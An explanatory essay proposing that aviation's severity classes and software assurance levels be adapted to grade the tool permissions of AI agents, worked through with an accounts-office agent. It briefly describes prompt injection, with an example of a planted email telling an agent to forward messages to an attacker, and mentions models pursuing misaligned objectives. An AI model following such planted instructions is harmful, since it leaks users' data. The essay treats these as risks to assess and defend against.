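# Assigning criticality levels to the tool permissions of AI agents

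## AI agents' tools and aviation's hazard classes

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling outside software, with some freedom to choose which calls to make. An agent in a company's accounts office might read files on the shared drive, run short programs to reconcile spreadsheets, email suppliers and pay their invoices. Before deploying it, the company has to decide how much scrutiny each of these four permissions deserves.

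Two sensible managers could rank an agent's rights to read files, send email, pay invoices and run code differently by risk. Paying invoices sends money out of the company. But the right to run code may include the other three, because a program that the agent writes and runs can also send email, and can move money if it can reach the bank credentials. Reading files is risky when a file contains instructions from a stranger. Even an agreed ranking doesn't settle what the company should do about the riskiest right.

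Aircraft certification has an established procedure in which engineers list the aircraft's functions, grade each by how severe the effects of its failure would be, and develop the functions with more severe grades more rigorously. The same procedure might set graded requirements for what an AI agent may do. Cox (2024), in *AI-DAL*, proposed design assurance for whole AI systems in production, and some developers rate individual tools by risk, but no published scheme appears to combine the two. Applying the procedure to tool permissions is therefore still a proposal, although aviation has used it for decades.

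### How a tool call reaches the outside world

A tool is a software function that the agent can call to read or change something outside the model. A tool call is one use of a tool with particular arguments, such as which supplier to pay, how much, and from which account. The US standards agency NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools to take "discretionary actions". This discretion separates an agent from an ordinary payments script, which calls the bank at the point where a programmer wrote the call.

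The model never runs anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a round trip between the model and the software around it. With a permission check added, an invoice payment would go like this:

1. The surrounding software sends the model the task, along with a description of each available tool and the arguments it takes.
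2. The model replies with a structured request that contains the tool's name, the supplier's account number and the amount. No money has moved yet.
3. The software compares the request with the agent's permissions.
4. If the request passes, the software carries it out, here by sending a payment order to the bank under the company's credentials.
5. The software returns the bank's response to the model, which picks its next step. The loop goes on until the model stops requesting tools.

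Engineers call the surrounding software the harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) divides it into eight layers, one of which does the job in step 3, deciding when a proposed action may become an external one. A program or a person can therefore still stop the payment after the model requests it and before the request reaches the bank. The company cannot step in this way for every tool. Anthropic runs web search and some code execution on its own servers, and the work is usually complete before the company's software sees the response. The company decides once, when it enables the tool, and cannot inspect each call before it runs.

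A permission is the agent's standing right to use a tool or a credential, with any limits attached. The same payment tool could come with permission to pay anyone any sum, or to pay only known suppliers up to €500. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists three settings that users can choose for each action: always allow, needs approval, and block. A user might let the agent read a calendar freely but want an approval prompt, a request that a person confirm the call, before it sends an invitation. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, the predominant open standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. It leaves the form of that control to application developers, so two products with identical tools can differ considerably in which calls they allow.

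Permissions also differ by where the agent uses them. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which grew out of a workshop with about 140 experts, sorts access into read-only, constrained write and full write, and classifies each level by whether the surroundings are trusted or untrusted. The accounts agent has read-only access to the shared drive, but the surroundings are untrusted because the drive holds documents that outsiders sent in. Its permission to make payments is a constrained write if the company sets a cap, and a full write otherwise.

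In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow their instructions. In Anthropic's example, an email in the user's inbox contains an instruction to forward the last ten messages to an attacker's address, and a vulnerable model might follow it.

The tools people give AI agents have been shifting from reading towards acting. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public tools into those that perceive, those that reason and those that act on the outside world. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein could not observe whether anyone called the tools after downloading them, so the figures are better evidence of what people equip agents to do than of what agents do. Stein studied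 tools because whether a model's error does damage outside the conversation depends on the tools it can use, and the same reasoning applies to the accounts office.

### Five grades of failure

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote its safety-assessment rules for large aircraft in 2024. One reason, according to FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), is that aircraft systems have become much more integrated since the older criteria were set in 1970, so the requirements for different systems could leave a hazard uncovered. The definitions below come from the accompanying guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes one acceptable way to comply, though manufacturers may propose another.

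The FAA assigns one of five severity classes to each failure condition, a harmful state caused by failures or errors and described by its effect on the aircraft and on people. For example, a crew's inability to talk to anyone on the ground is a failure condition, whether the failure behind it is a burnt-out power supply or something else. For every class except the mildest, the FAA limits how often the condition may occur.

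| Severity class | Effect | Example | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | Passenger entertainment stops working | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew, or some physical discomfort in the cabin | The public address system fails | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, significantly more work for the crew, or physical distress, possibly with injuries | All communication functions fail | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
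| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to perform reliably, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | One pilot's main display shows the wrong pitch or roll | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Every display of pitch and roll fails, including the standby | About 1 in a billion or less |

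The last three examples are the FAA's classifications, from its guidance on cockpit displays, *AC 25-11B* (2014). The FAA warns that a different design, or a crew with fewer ways of coping, can move a condition up or down a class.

The probabilities are averages over the whole life of an aircraft type, calculated by dividing the predicted number of occurrences by the total hours the fleet flies. Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. At the maximum probability allowed for its class, a minor failure condition would happen about 60 times to each aircraft. A major one would happen 600 times across the fleet, so many aircraft would never experience it. A hazardous one would happen six times across the fleet. A catastrophic one would probably never happen, since the expected number is 0.06.

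The FAA requires no probability calculation for minor conditions, because it regards ordinary industry practice as good enough. For catastrophic conditions, it usually requires more than a calculation. The manufacturer also has to show that no single failure can cause the condition, and the FAA wants engineering judgement as well because such small probabilities are so uncertain.

The classes rank failures rather than equipment, and one piece of equipment can fail in several ways. In the FAA's display examples, losing both pilots' main displays of pitch and roll is major to hazardous, while misleading information on both is catastrophic. A pilot facing a blank screen will turn to the standby instrument, but one facing a plausible wrong reading may not. Similarly, if the accounts agent's payment tool stops working, suppliers wait a day, but if it pays the wrong account, the money may be gone.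 The importance of a piece of equipment doesn't determine its class either. The law requires transponders, whose failure may be no worse than minor, but not automatic flight systems, whose failure can be catastrophic. Likewise, the tool that the office uses most, or could least do without, won't necessarily get the highest grade.

### Severity, likelihood, risk and assurance

Severity is how bad the effect of a failure condition is, and likelihood is how often the condition occurs. Risk combines the two, most simply by multiplying them. Assurance, by contrast, concerns the grounds for believing that a component does what it should. Aviation uses the term "development assurance" for planned work that gives confidence that the developers found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

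Aviation engineers assess severity before likelihood. Early in the design, they carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they systematically list each function's failure conditions and assign each condition a severity class. The severity class then determines how likely the failure is allowed to be and how rigorous the development work must be, expressed as an assurance level from A, the strictest, to E. A manufacturer cannot justify less rigorous development by arguing that a failure seems unlikely. Nobody can test every state that complex software might enter, so an estimate that errors are rare would itself need to be supported by development assurance.

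Risk tiers for agents tend to mix these ideas. *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, a summary of OpenAI's advice to developers, recommends rating each tool low, medium or high by reversibility, access level and financial impact. Reversibility and financial impact are aspects of severity. Access level describes how far the tool reaches, which affects how bad a failure could be and perhaps also how many chances there are for one. The NIST workshop's "risk-based" approach likewise considers both the severity of possible harms and how critical the tool is to causing them, and NIST concedes that the result will depend on how someone deploys the tool.

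A tier that merges severity and likelihood may be adequate for deciding where to focus attention day to day, but it is a poor basis for assurance. If the accounts agent also books meeting rooms, gets one booking in 100 wrong and wastes €50 each time, the expected loss is 50 cents per booking. If it sends one payment in 100,000 to the wrong account and loses €50,000 each time, the expected loss is also 50 cents per payment, so a merged tier would treat the two tools alike. Aviation's method would separate them by severity. It would also require evidence for the figure of one in 100,000, because a merged tier assumes the reliability that assurance is supposed to establish.

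Safeguards make the confusion worse. Suppose the company adds a guard, a separate and simpler program that checks every payee and can block the payment, and then reclassifies payments as low risk. A tester who sees "low risk" may test the guard less thoroughly, although the company now relies on it to stop bad payments. If the label had recorded severity, it would have stayed high, and the tester would have known how reliable the guard had to be.

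### The premises of a transfer

Extending the method to the accounts agent requires accepting seven premises. Premises 1 to 3 are used to assign a level to each permission, and premises 4 to 7 determine how useful that level is.

1. A tool can stand in for an aircraft function. "Pay an invoice" has a definite purpose, so an assessor can say what failing at it would mean. "Run code" is a much poorer fit, because code can do almost anything.
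2. Assessors can grade a tool's failures by severity. The FAA's classes rest on injuries, safety margins and crew workload, whereas the accounts agent would mostly lose money or leak data.
3. The grade can fix the evidence that a developer has to produce before the company grants the permission.
4. That evidence justifies confidence. Aviation's method relies on checking a design against written requirements, and no one has written requirements that settle which tool call a language model will choose next.
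5. Assessors can take tools one at a time. The FAA makes no such assumption even for aircraft. In its display guidance, losing all navigation information is major and so is losing all communication, but losing both, with no way to restore the navigation displays, is catastrophic.
6. Failures are accidents. The FAA counts weather and bird strikes among the external events that an assessment has to consider, and it leaves sabotage out of that category. Prompt injection is deliberate, and NIST adds a case that is neither accident nor attack in the usual sense, a model that pursues misaligned objectives although nobody has tampered with it.
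7. People can catch what slips through. The FAA allows a manufacturer to count on the flight crew's response to a failure, provided that the crew will recognise it and have time to act, and it does not accept crew action as a substitute for sound design. The accounts office would rely on approval prompts, and Anthropic acknowledges that users who see many of them sometimes tune them out.

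## How aviation turns a hazard class into development requirements

The aviation industry's usual worked example is wheel braking. *AIR6110 Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example*, from SAE International, the engineering body that publishes the industry's development guidelines, follows the brakes of an imaginary airliner from the whole aircraft down to a single computer. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, at an Italian research institute and Boeing, rebuilt the example as a mathematical model in *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (2015). The airliner, called the S18, carries 300 to 350 passengers and has eight braked wheels. A computer turns the pilots' pedal movements into hydraulic pressure.

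### A functional hazard assessment of wheel braking

The engineers begin by naming the function. They list nine basic functions of the S18, including control on the ground, and divide them into narrower functions until they reach one specific enough to assess, here "decelerate using wheel braking". The name doesn't include pumps or computers because the FAA wants engineers to consider what the function does for the aircraft rather than how it will be built.

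Then they list the ways the function can fail. Braking can be completely or partly lost. It can be wrong, for example if the wheels on one side brake harder and pull the aircraft sideways. It can be uncommanded, so that the brakes come on although nobody pressed a pedal. Any of these failures may also be unannounced, meaning the crew gets no warning. The checklist in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* also includes bad timing, human error, and hazards that arise when the function works as intended.

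For each failure, the engineers work out the effect in each phase of flight and assign a severity class. The class determines the assurance level: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect. The ministry's example of a failure is the loss of all ability to slow down on the ground.

| Phase | Does the crew know? | Effect | Severity class | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
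| Landing or rejected take-off | No | The aircraft runs off the end of the runway at high speed | Catastrophic | A |
| Landing | Yes | The crew picks a more suitable airport, alerts its emergency services and prepares the passengers | Hazardous | B |
| Taxiing | No | The aircraft hits a building, a vehicle or another aircraft at low speed | Major | C |
| Taxiing | Yes | The crew steers clear of obstacles | No safety effect | E |

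The ministry labels all four conditions "unannunciated", probably by mistake, because in two of them the crew is clearly acting on a warning. The function takes the level of its worst failure condition, so slowing down on the ground is a level A function.

A warning lowers the severity of the landing case by one hazard class and the taxiing case by two. But the FAA also expects engineers to treat loss of the warning as a separate failure condition, normally classified as major.

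Timing matters just as much for uncommanded braking. In the S18 requirements that Bozzano and colleagues used, the brakes may lock all the wheels early in the take-off run no more than about once in 10 million flight hours, the limit for a hazardous condition. Once the aircraft is going too fast to abandon the take-off safely, the limit for uncommanded braking on all wheels is once in a billion flight hours, the limit for a catastrophic condition. Undetected braking on a single wheel has the same catastrophic limit, although it sounds much milder than locking all eight. Loss of all wheel braking has the hazardous limit, one class below the ministry's loss of all deceleration, probably because an aircraft without wheel brakes can still use reverse thrust and spoilers.

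The assigned class also depends on convention. Running off the runway, called an excursion, is one of the most common types of aviation accident, yet certification authorities classified it differently for years. FAA policy treated an uncontrolled excursion as catastrophic at around 30 knots or more and as hazardous below that, though manufacturers could argue for another class. The European authority had its own scale. In November 2024, after the problem had been on their agenda for seven years, the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities published a common scale in CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024). An excursion is now at least major at up to 30 knots, at least hazardous between 30 and 60, and catastrophic above 60. On speed alone, an excursion at 45 knots would have been catastrophic under the FAA's policy and is now hazardous. Software whose failure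 could cause it could therefore move from level A to level B with no change to the aircraft. Manufacturers may also assume that no buildings or vehicles stand beside the runway, because nobody could assess every airport.

The FAA doesn't require this analysis for some brake failures, because the circumstances vary too much for anyone to work out how often the failures would happen or how they would end. Instead, a separate rule limits the damage by stating that a single brake failure may at most double the aircraft's stopping distance. A cap on the accounts agent's payments would follow the same logic.

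### Levels for functions and for components

Engineers use three main documents to get from the hazard to finished software:

- **ARP4754B**, from SAE, covers the development of functions and systems. Engineers write requirements for the aircraft, allocate them to systems and then to hardware and software, and check that the result meets them.
- **ARP4761A**, also from SAE, covers safety assessment. It includes the functional hazard assessment and the later analyses of whether the design meets its safety targets.
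- **DO-178C**, from the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, covers software. Developers come to it with a level that the safety assessment has already set.

SAE released ARP4754B and ARP4761A in December 2023 and moved the detailed rules for assigning levels into ARP4761A. According to *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, a guide from the requirements software vendor Jama Software, ARP4761A also has separate hazard assessments for the aircraft and for its systems.

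A function's level sets how carefully engineers develop and check its requirements and the overall design. Each software or hardware component that carries out the function also has its own level, which SAE calls an item level. This sets how carefully engineers develop that component.

The distinction matters because software can be free of programming errors and still be dangerous. Suppose engineers specify that the brakes may work only when the wheels are turning quickly, forgetting that the wheels may hardly turn on a flooded runway. Programmers could implement that requirement perfectly, and testers could confirm it. The mistake is in the requirement, so the engineers have to find it when they develop the function.

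If only one computer protects the aircraft from a catastrophic failure, the function and the computer's software both need level A. If several independent components protect the aircraft, some of them may have a lower level than the function.

### What a level changes in DO-178C

Developers using DO-178C must meet a set of objectives, which are statements they support with evidence. One objective is that the software's high-level requirements comply with the system requirements. Developers can propose their own ways of meeting an objective. The level determines how many objectives apply and how many need independence, meaning that someone other than the author checks the work.

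| Level | Objectives | With independence | Structural test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions, and each condition within a decision |
| B | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | 0 | 0 | None |

RTCA sells the standard, but *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study that the FAA sponsored, publicly lists the standard's objectives. In that list, level B adds seven objectives and 13 independence requirements to those of level C, which matches the table.

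The largest increase in objectives is between levels D and C. At level D, developers mainly have to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements and handles abnormal inputs. At level C, they also have to write detailed low-level requirements and check the software's architecture and source code. From level C to level A, the number of objectives rises by only nine, but the number that need independence rises from five to 30.

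Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. Suppose the brake computer brakes automatically if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot has armed the system or the crew has rejected the take-off. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line of the program, so a single test in which the brakes come on is enough for this rule. Decision coverage also requires a test in which the rule as a whole is false, for instance because the aircraft is in the air.

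Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage. For each of the three conditions, the testers have to show that changing it alone can change the outcome. Here that takes four tests, out of eight possible combinations. If a programmer had reversed the check for a rejected take-off, both of the tests needed for level B could still pass, but the tests for level A would expose the mistake.

### Why software gets no failure probability

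A manufacturer can estimate how often a hydraulic pump wears out by recording the failures of many pumps. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails when it receives inputs that trigger an error, and every copy contains the same errors. One could still try to measure how often it fails by running it for a long time and counting failures.

The trouble is how long the test would take. Suppose that the software has a probability p of failing in any given hour, and that the hours are independent of each other. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run so long that software with a failure rate of p would have only a 5% chance of getting through it. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, which is about 3. So the number of failure-free hours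 needed is:

n ≈ 3 / p

For 99% confidence, it is about 4.6 / p. The formula works equally well for separate trials, such as payments.

This is practical for modest targets. For example, the reactor protection system at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, according to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. Testers could support that figure by running about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure. To show that the accounts agent sends at most one payment in 100,000 to the wrong account, the company would need about 300,000 correct payments in a row.

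For a catastrophic failure condition, with a limit of one in a billion per flight hour, the test would take 3 billion hours. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 50 times the lifetime flying of the imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft. If the software failed once during the test, the test would need about 4.7 billion hours in total. If the developers then fixed the error, they would have a new version and, strictly, would need to restart the test.

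In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded from this kind of calculation that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the rate at which developers find and fix errors, still require excessive testing.

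Another possible shortcut is to have two teams write the program separately, which relies on the two versions failing independently. If they did, and each failed once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, and testing each version would take 300,000 hours. Butler and Finelli challenged the assumption of independence. Two teams may misread the same requirement or mishandle the same difficult case. To find out how often both versions fail together, testers would have to measure a very rare event, which was the original problem.

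DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Engineers therefore assign software a level instead of a failure probability. When they calculate how often the S18 might lose its brakes, they can use measured failure rates for pumps and valves, but for programming errors they rely on the rigour of the software's development.

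The one-in-a-billion figure was partly a convenience. The FAA traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one in 10 million. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The FAA still uses this figure, but only for hazards that engineers can control statistically, and it doesn't treat it as a target for the accident rate.

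### Single failures and independent components

No single failure may be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability. The FAA tells engineers to assume that any one component will fail during any flight, and to design the aircraft to survive the failure. It makes an exception only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree that the failure would not occur, and manufacturers can't use probabilities to argue for one.

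Two failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two brake computers could fail together if they share a power supply, a sensor or a design error. Engineers call a shared source of failure a common cause, and the FAA expects them to look for any that could disable both a system and its safeguard.

The S18's designers started with one brake computer and one hydraulic circuit with an emergency reserve of pressure. Bozzano and colleagues recount that the designers added a second computer and a second circuit after a first safety assessment. If the normal circuit loses pressure, a valve switches to the second, and if that circuit's pump also fails, the emergency reserve takes over. After later comparing costs, the designers replaced the two computers with a single two-channel unit, which was cheaper and easier to maintain but had to meet the same safety requirements.

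A backup is useless if it has already failed unnoticed. The FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical. Otherwise, one acceptable solution is to check the backup often enough that the chance of its being broken at any time is no more than one in 1,000. If a second failure would then be catastrophic, that second failure can be allowed to happen about once in a million flight hours, because one in 1,000 times one in a million is one in a billion.

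Independence can also reduce the level that a component needs. SAE's rules offer two arrangements for a catastrophic failure condition that can happen only if several independent components fail:

- One component has level A, and the others have at least level C.
- Two components have level B, and any others have at least level C.

A component needs a higher level than this if its own errors could cause something worse. Adding components doesn't relax the rule, so even three at level C would not be enough. For a hazardous condition, the options are either one component at level B or two at level C, with any others at level D or above.

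For example, the S18's brake computer has a command part that calculates the braking and a monitor that checks whether the computer is working properly. If the monitor finds a fault, a valve shuts off the normal hydraulic circuit and the pilots brake through a mechanical link from the pedals. If a catastrophic condition required both parts to fail, the engineers could develop the command part at level A and the monitor at level C, or both at level B. They would first have to show, with the rigour of level A, that no shared requirement or design error could defeat both parts.

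These rules are hard to reconcile with Butler and Finelli's result. If nobody can measure whether two programs fail independently at very low rates, developers have to justify a lower level by how they kept the programs separate. Engineers can check the designs for shared parts and requirements, but not for every way two teams might make the same mistake.

### The evidence that rigour works

There is little direct evidence that software developed to meet more objectives fails less often. Such evidence is hard to obtain through testing, because if level A and level B software both fail too rarely to measure, nobody can compare their failure rates.

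DO-178C itself gives few reasons why its objectives are sufficient for safety. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the argument using only the standard and its official supporting material. In many places they found no explanation of why a group of objectives was enough, so they had to assert that meeting the objectives is sufficient, which is the point a sceptic would question.

The FAA has kept the probability limits that began with Concorde because it judges that aircraft in service have continued to achieve acceptable safety. This service record is good evidence for the whole approach, which also includes backup systems, conservative design, trained crews and maintenance. It is much weaker evidence for the levels themselves, because there is no comparable fleet whose critical software met only the level C objectives.

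Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction is also a partial defence of the objectives, because many of them turn out to have sensible purposes. If developers don't label each version of the software, for instance, nobody can be sure that the test results belong to the version on the aircraft. Without a system for reporting problems, someone may find an error that no one fixes. In the reconstruction, all the differences between level A, the highest, and level B concern confidence that the software is correct. On this reading, a level A certificate gives stronger grounds for trusting the software but doesn't promise a particular failure rate.

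Those grounds depend heavily on the system requirements and the safety assessment, both of which come from outside DO-178C. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* uses the wheel-brake example to argue that the established assessment is limited for modern, software-heavy aircraft, where flawed requirements and harmful interactions have become harder to recognise. When Bozzano and colleagues checked the S18's successive designs by computer, they found that one flaw affected more of them than SAE's engineers had reported, which slightly supports this argument.

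## Whether the tool, the credential or the single call should carry the level

Engineers can grade "decelerate using wheel braking" because they know what the brakes are for and what they can do. The pressure on each wheel lies between zero and a maximum, so it can go wrong in only a few ways. A tool is an interface whose effect depends on the arguments the agent supplies and on what the tool is connected to. The *Tools* part of the current Model Context Protocol specification includes an example called execute_sql, which takes a region and a database query. An agent could use it to look up a supplier's address or, if its database account allows, to delete every supplier's record.

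Before assigning criticality levels, a company has to decide what to grade. It could grade the tool by name, the credential the tool uses, each call with its arguments, or the purpose the call serves, such as "pay approved suppliers". Aviation's method requires evidence before the aircraft flies, so it matters how much an assessor can settle before deployment.

| Unit | What an assessor can settle before deployment | What becomes clear only at run time |
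|---|---|---|
| Tool name | What kind of action the tool claims to perform | The arguments, and so the actual effect |
| Credential | Everything the account can reach, and any limits on it | Which of those things the agent does |
| Single call | The rule for grading calls | The call, and so its grade |
| Purpose | What failure would mean, and how bad it would be | Whether a particular call serves the purpose |

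### Tool names and developers' hints

Grading tools by name takes little effort. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, used keywords to grade 968 tools for a monitor that reads a language model's internal activity just before the model acts. They rated 920 tools low risk, mostly search and lookup tools. They rated 27 medium, for contained writing or creation, and 21 high, for logins, outgoing messages and dangerous execution. "run-code" is medium, while "python_exec" and "shell-exec" are high. These ratings might be right if run-code works in a sealed environment and the other two don't, but the names don't show whether that is the case.

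Tatsat and Shater of Barclays call the scheme heuristic. Their main monitor predicted the right tier about 90% of the time on data like its training data, but less than half the time on a different benchmark. They suspect this is partly because risk looks different from one set of tools to another.

A tool's name may not be enough to identify it. In the Model Context Protocol, agents get their tools from programs called servers, and a tool's name needs to be unique only within its server. Two servers can both offer a tool called "search", and a server can change its tools over time. An assessor would therefore have to record at least the server and version that the level applied to.

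Developers can describe a tool's behaviour more fully by adding annotations to its definition. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) explained the four behavioural annotations and the cautious assumption that applies if a developer omits one.

| Annotation | Question it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
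| Destructive | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add to it? | Yes |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | No |
| Open-world | Does the tool deal with things outside a closed system? | Yes |

All four annotations are only hints, because the application running the agent cannot verify them. A server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway. The current specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), released in July, still requires applications to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server. In practice, most applications trust any server the user installs.

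Even truthful annotations are a poor guide to severity. The maintainers advise developers to mark a tool as non-destructive if it only adds things. A payment adds a transaction and an email adds a message, so a careful developer could mark both tools non-destructive, even though the payment and the email may be irreversible. An annotation also describes the whole tool, so the developer of execute_sql has to annotate it for the worst possible query. For a tool that runs any command, accurate annotations are the same as the defaults, so the assessor learns nothing new from them.

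Annotations are more useful for deciding when to ask for confirmation, such as before an agent deletes old files. The maintainers recommend sandboxes and network controls for guarantees. They are also discussing whether to determine some annotations at run time.

### Credentials

A bank checks the credential that arrives with a payment order, not the name of the tool that sent it. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) lists 15 permissions for an imaginary software company, each corresponding to a type of credential that the company could issue. Noyan rejected "internal search" as a permission because no single credential would grant it, and separated reading from writing wherever the security consequences differ. Each permission also has a risk tier that determines whether the company refuses it by default, grants it with a justification or permits it by default.

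Credentials suit assurance well because the company can list every credential before deployment and find out what each one gives access to. The bank enforces the limits on its own side, whatever the model does, and an agent cannot use a credential it doesn't have. The current Model Context Protocol specification also lets a server show an agent only the tools that the agent's credentials permit.

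It is hard to predict which credentials each department will need. Noyan set maximum permissions for six departments, then had a language model invent 600 plausible office tasks without seeing the list of permissions. In 46 cases, a task needed a permission that the department didn't have. Finance, for example, had no access to the issue tracker. Most of these tasks were realistic, so the limits were wrong. Noyan revised the limits and the company policy, generated the tasks again, and found only three such cases. The tasks are synthetic and Noyan hasn't yet tested the full design, but the exercise is an easy way to find missing requirements before an agent starts work.

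Noyan also labelled a sample of 60 tasks by hand. These labels matched the language model's on 97% of decisions about which permissions a task needed, but on only 60% of ratings of how sensitive the task was. This suggests assessors will find it easier to list permissions than to grade them.

Credentials are coarse. One of Noyan's permissions covers web requests both to the company's own servers and to any site on the internet. Noyan acknowledges that banning such a permission would disrupt legitimate work unless the company could also restrict the arguments. Similarly, a credential that can be used to pay a €10 invoice can be used to pay a €100,000 one unless somebody has set a cap.

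### Single calls

Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, grades each call together with its arguments. In Younesi's system, a small language model proposes the agent's next action, and a gate hands the action to a larger model if it looks doubtful. The gate takes account of four risk tiers:

- **R0:** the call only reads something, such as a search of the calendar.
- **R1:** the call makes a small change that the user can undo, such as drafting an email.
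- **R2:** outsiders will see the result, or it affects money or privacy. Sending the email is an example.
- **R3:** the call destroys something or is hard to reverse, such as permanently deleting a file.

The same tool can fall into different tiers depending on its arguments. A narrow read may be R0, while a bulk export through the same tool may be R2 or R3. For the accounts agent, setting the level by the call's arguments would distinguish a €40 payment to a regular supplier from a €40,000 payment to a new one, which the tool's name and the credential cannot do.

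There is little evidence so far that the tiers prevent mistakes. Younesi ran the gate with and without the risk information, sending the same share of steps to the larger model both times. Both versions completed 82.7% of 52 test tasks. The version with risk information carried out two wrong actions in tier R2, and the version without it carried out three. A difference of one action is too small to show that the risk information helped, and Younesi doesn't claim that it did.

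The main difficulty for assurance is that a call doesn't exist until the agent makes it. The company can't ask for months of development evidence about a payment that the agent proposes two seconds before sending it. But the company can develop and test the rule that grades the calls in advance. If the rule grades a dangerous call too low, the call escapes the stricter treatment, so the rule needs the level of the worst call it could misjudge.

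The July version of the Model Context Protocol makes such rules easier to apply. Requests sent over the web must now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway between the agent and the tool can read it without opening the rest of the message. Developers can also copy selected arguments into headers. But in the execute_sql example, the header contains the region and not the query, so a gateway that reads only headers can't distinguish a lookup from a deletion. Headers also can't carry decimal numbers, so a developer would have to express a payment of €499.50 in cents or as text.

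### Purposes

"Pay approved suppliers" is the closest of the four units to an aircraft function. An assessor can go through its failures much as engineers did for the brakes. The agent might pay nobody, pay the wrong supplier or the wrong amount, pay twice, or pay when no invoice is due. The assessor can analyze these failures before the company chooses a bank or a tool, and most of the analysis would still apply if either changed.

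A purpose has to be fairly specific to be useful. Stein's study of public tools estimated each tool's stakes from the occupation it supported, using a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, although finance had unusually many tools for a high-stakes field. But within high-stakes occupations, the tools typically did the less critical work. Medical tools, for example, processed images but did not authorise prescriptions, so grading "medicine" as a single purpose would overrate most of them.

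Purposes are also hard to enforce, because a bank can't see why an agent is making a payment. Noyan's design addresses this with a separate classifier that reads the user's task and predicts which permissions it needs. An engineering agent that has to summarise a page would receive permission only to read pages. Noyan calls this the most precise layer of the design but also the easiest to attack, since anyone who can alter the task description can widen the permissions, up to the department's maximum. A legitimate task can also need more permissions than the classifier predicted. An agent investigating an alert may need only the issue tracker at first, but later need to read and run the source code.

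None of these papers combines the four units, but they fit together. The company can use the purpose to assess how severe a failure would be. It can then issue a credential that allows little beyond that purpose, and have software check the arguments of every call against written limits. The level would belong to the permission as a whole, meaning the tool, its credential and its limits. One payment tool could have two levels, a lower one for paying known suppliers up to €500 and a higher one for paying anybody else. If a call fell outside the limits of every permission the agent held, the software would block it.

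### Tools that can do anything

This arrangement depends on being able to list what a tool might do. That is not possible for a shell (which passes typed commands to the operating system), general code execution, or computer use (in which the agent operates a mouse and keyboard).

Under aviation's worst-case rule, a general-purpose tool takes the level of the worst effect its environment allows. The assessor therefore has to examine the files, credentials and network connections the tool can reach. If the accounts agent runs code on a machine that holds the bank credentials, "run code" needs at least the level of unrestricted payments, even if the agent has only used it to add up columns.

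Checking individual calls helps much less with code and computer-use tools than with payments. The argument to a code tool is a program, and no checker can predict the effect of every possible program. In computer use, the argument may be just a position on the screen, and a click there could close a window or confirm a transfer.

Broad categories of tools can hide differences in criticality. Participants in the NIST workshop suggested classifying tools by function, access, risk, reliability, form of interaction, ease of monitoring, and the agent's freedom to use them. NIST noted that several of these seven depend on things beyond the tool itself. Its list by function has 11 types, and one of them, "running code", includes both a sandboxed interpreter and general code execution, which could deserve very different levels. NIST's other classification, by permission and environment, comes closer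 to what an assessor needs. It puts a browser agent, a computer-use agent, and a coding agent in a trusted repository into three different groups, with the computer-use agent in the least restricted one.

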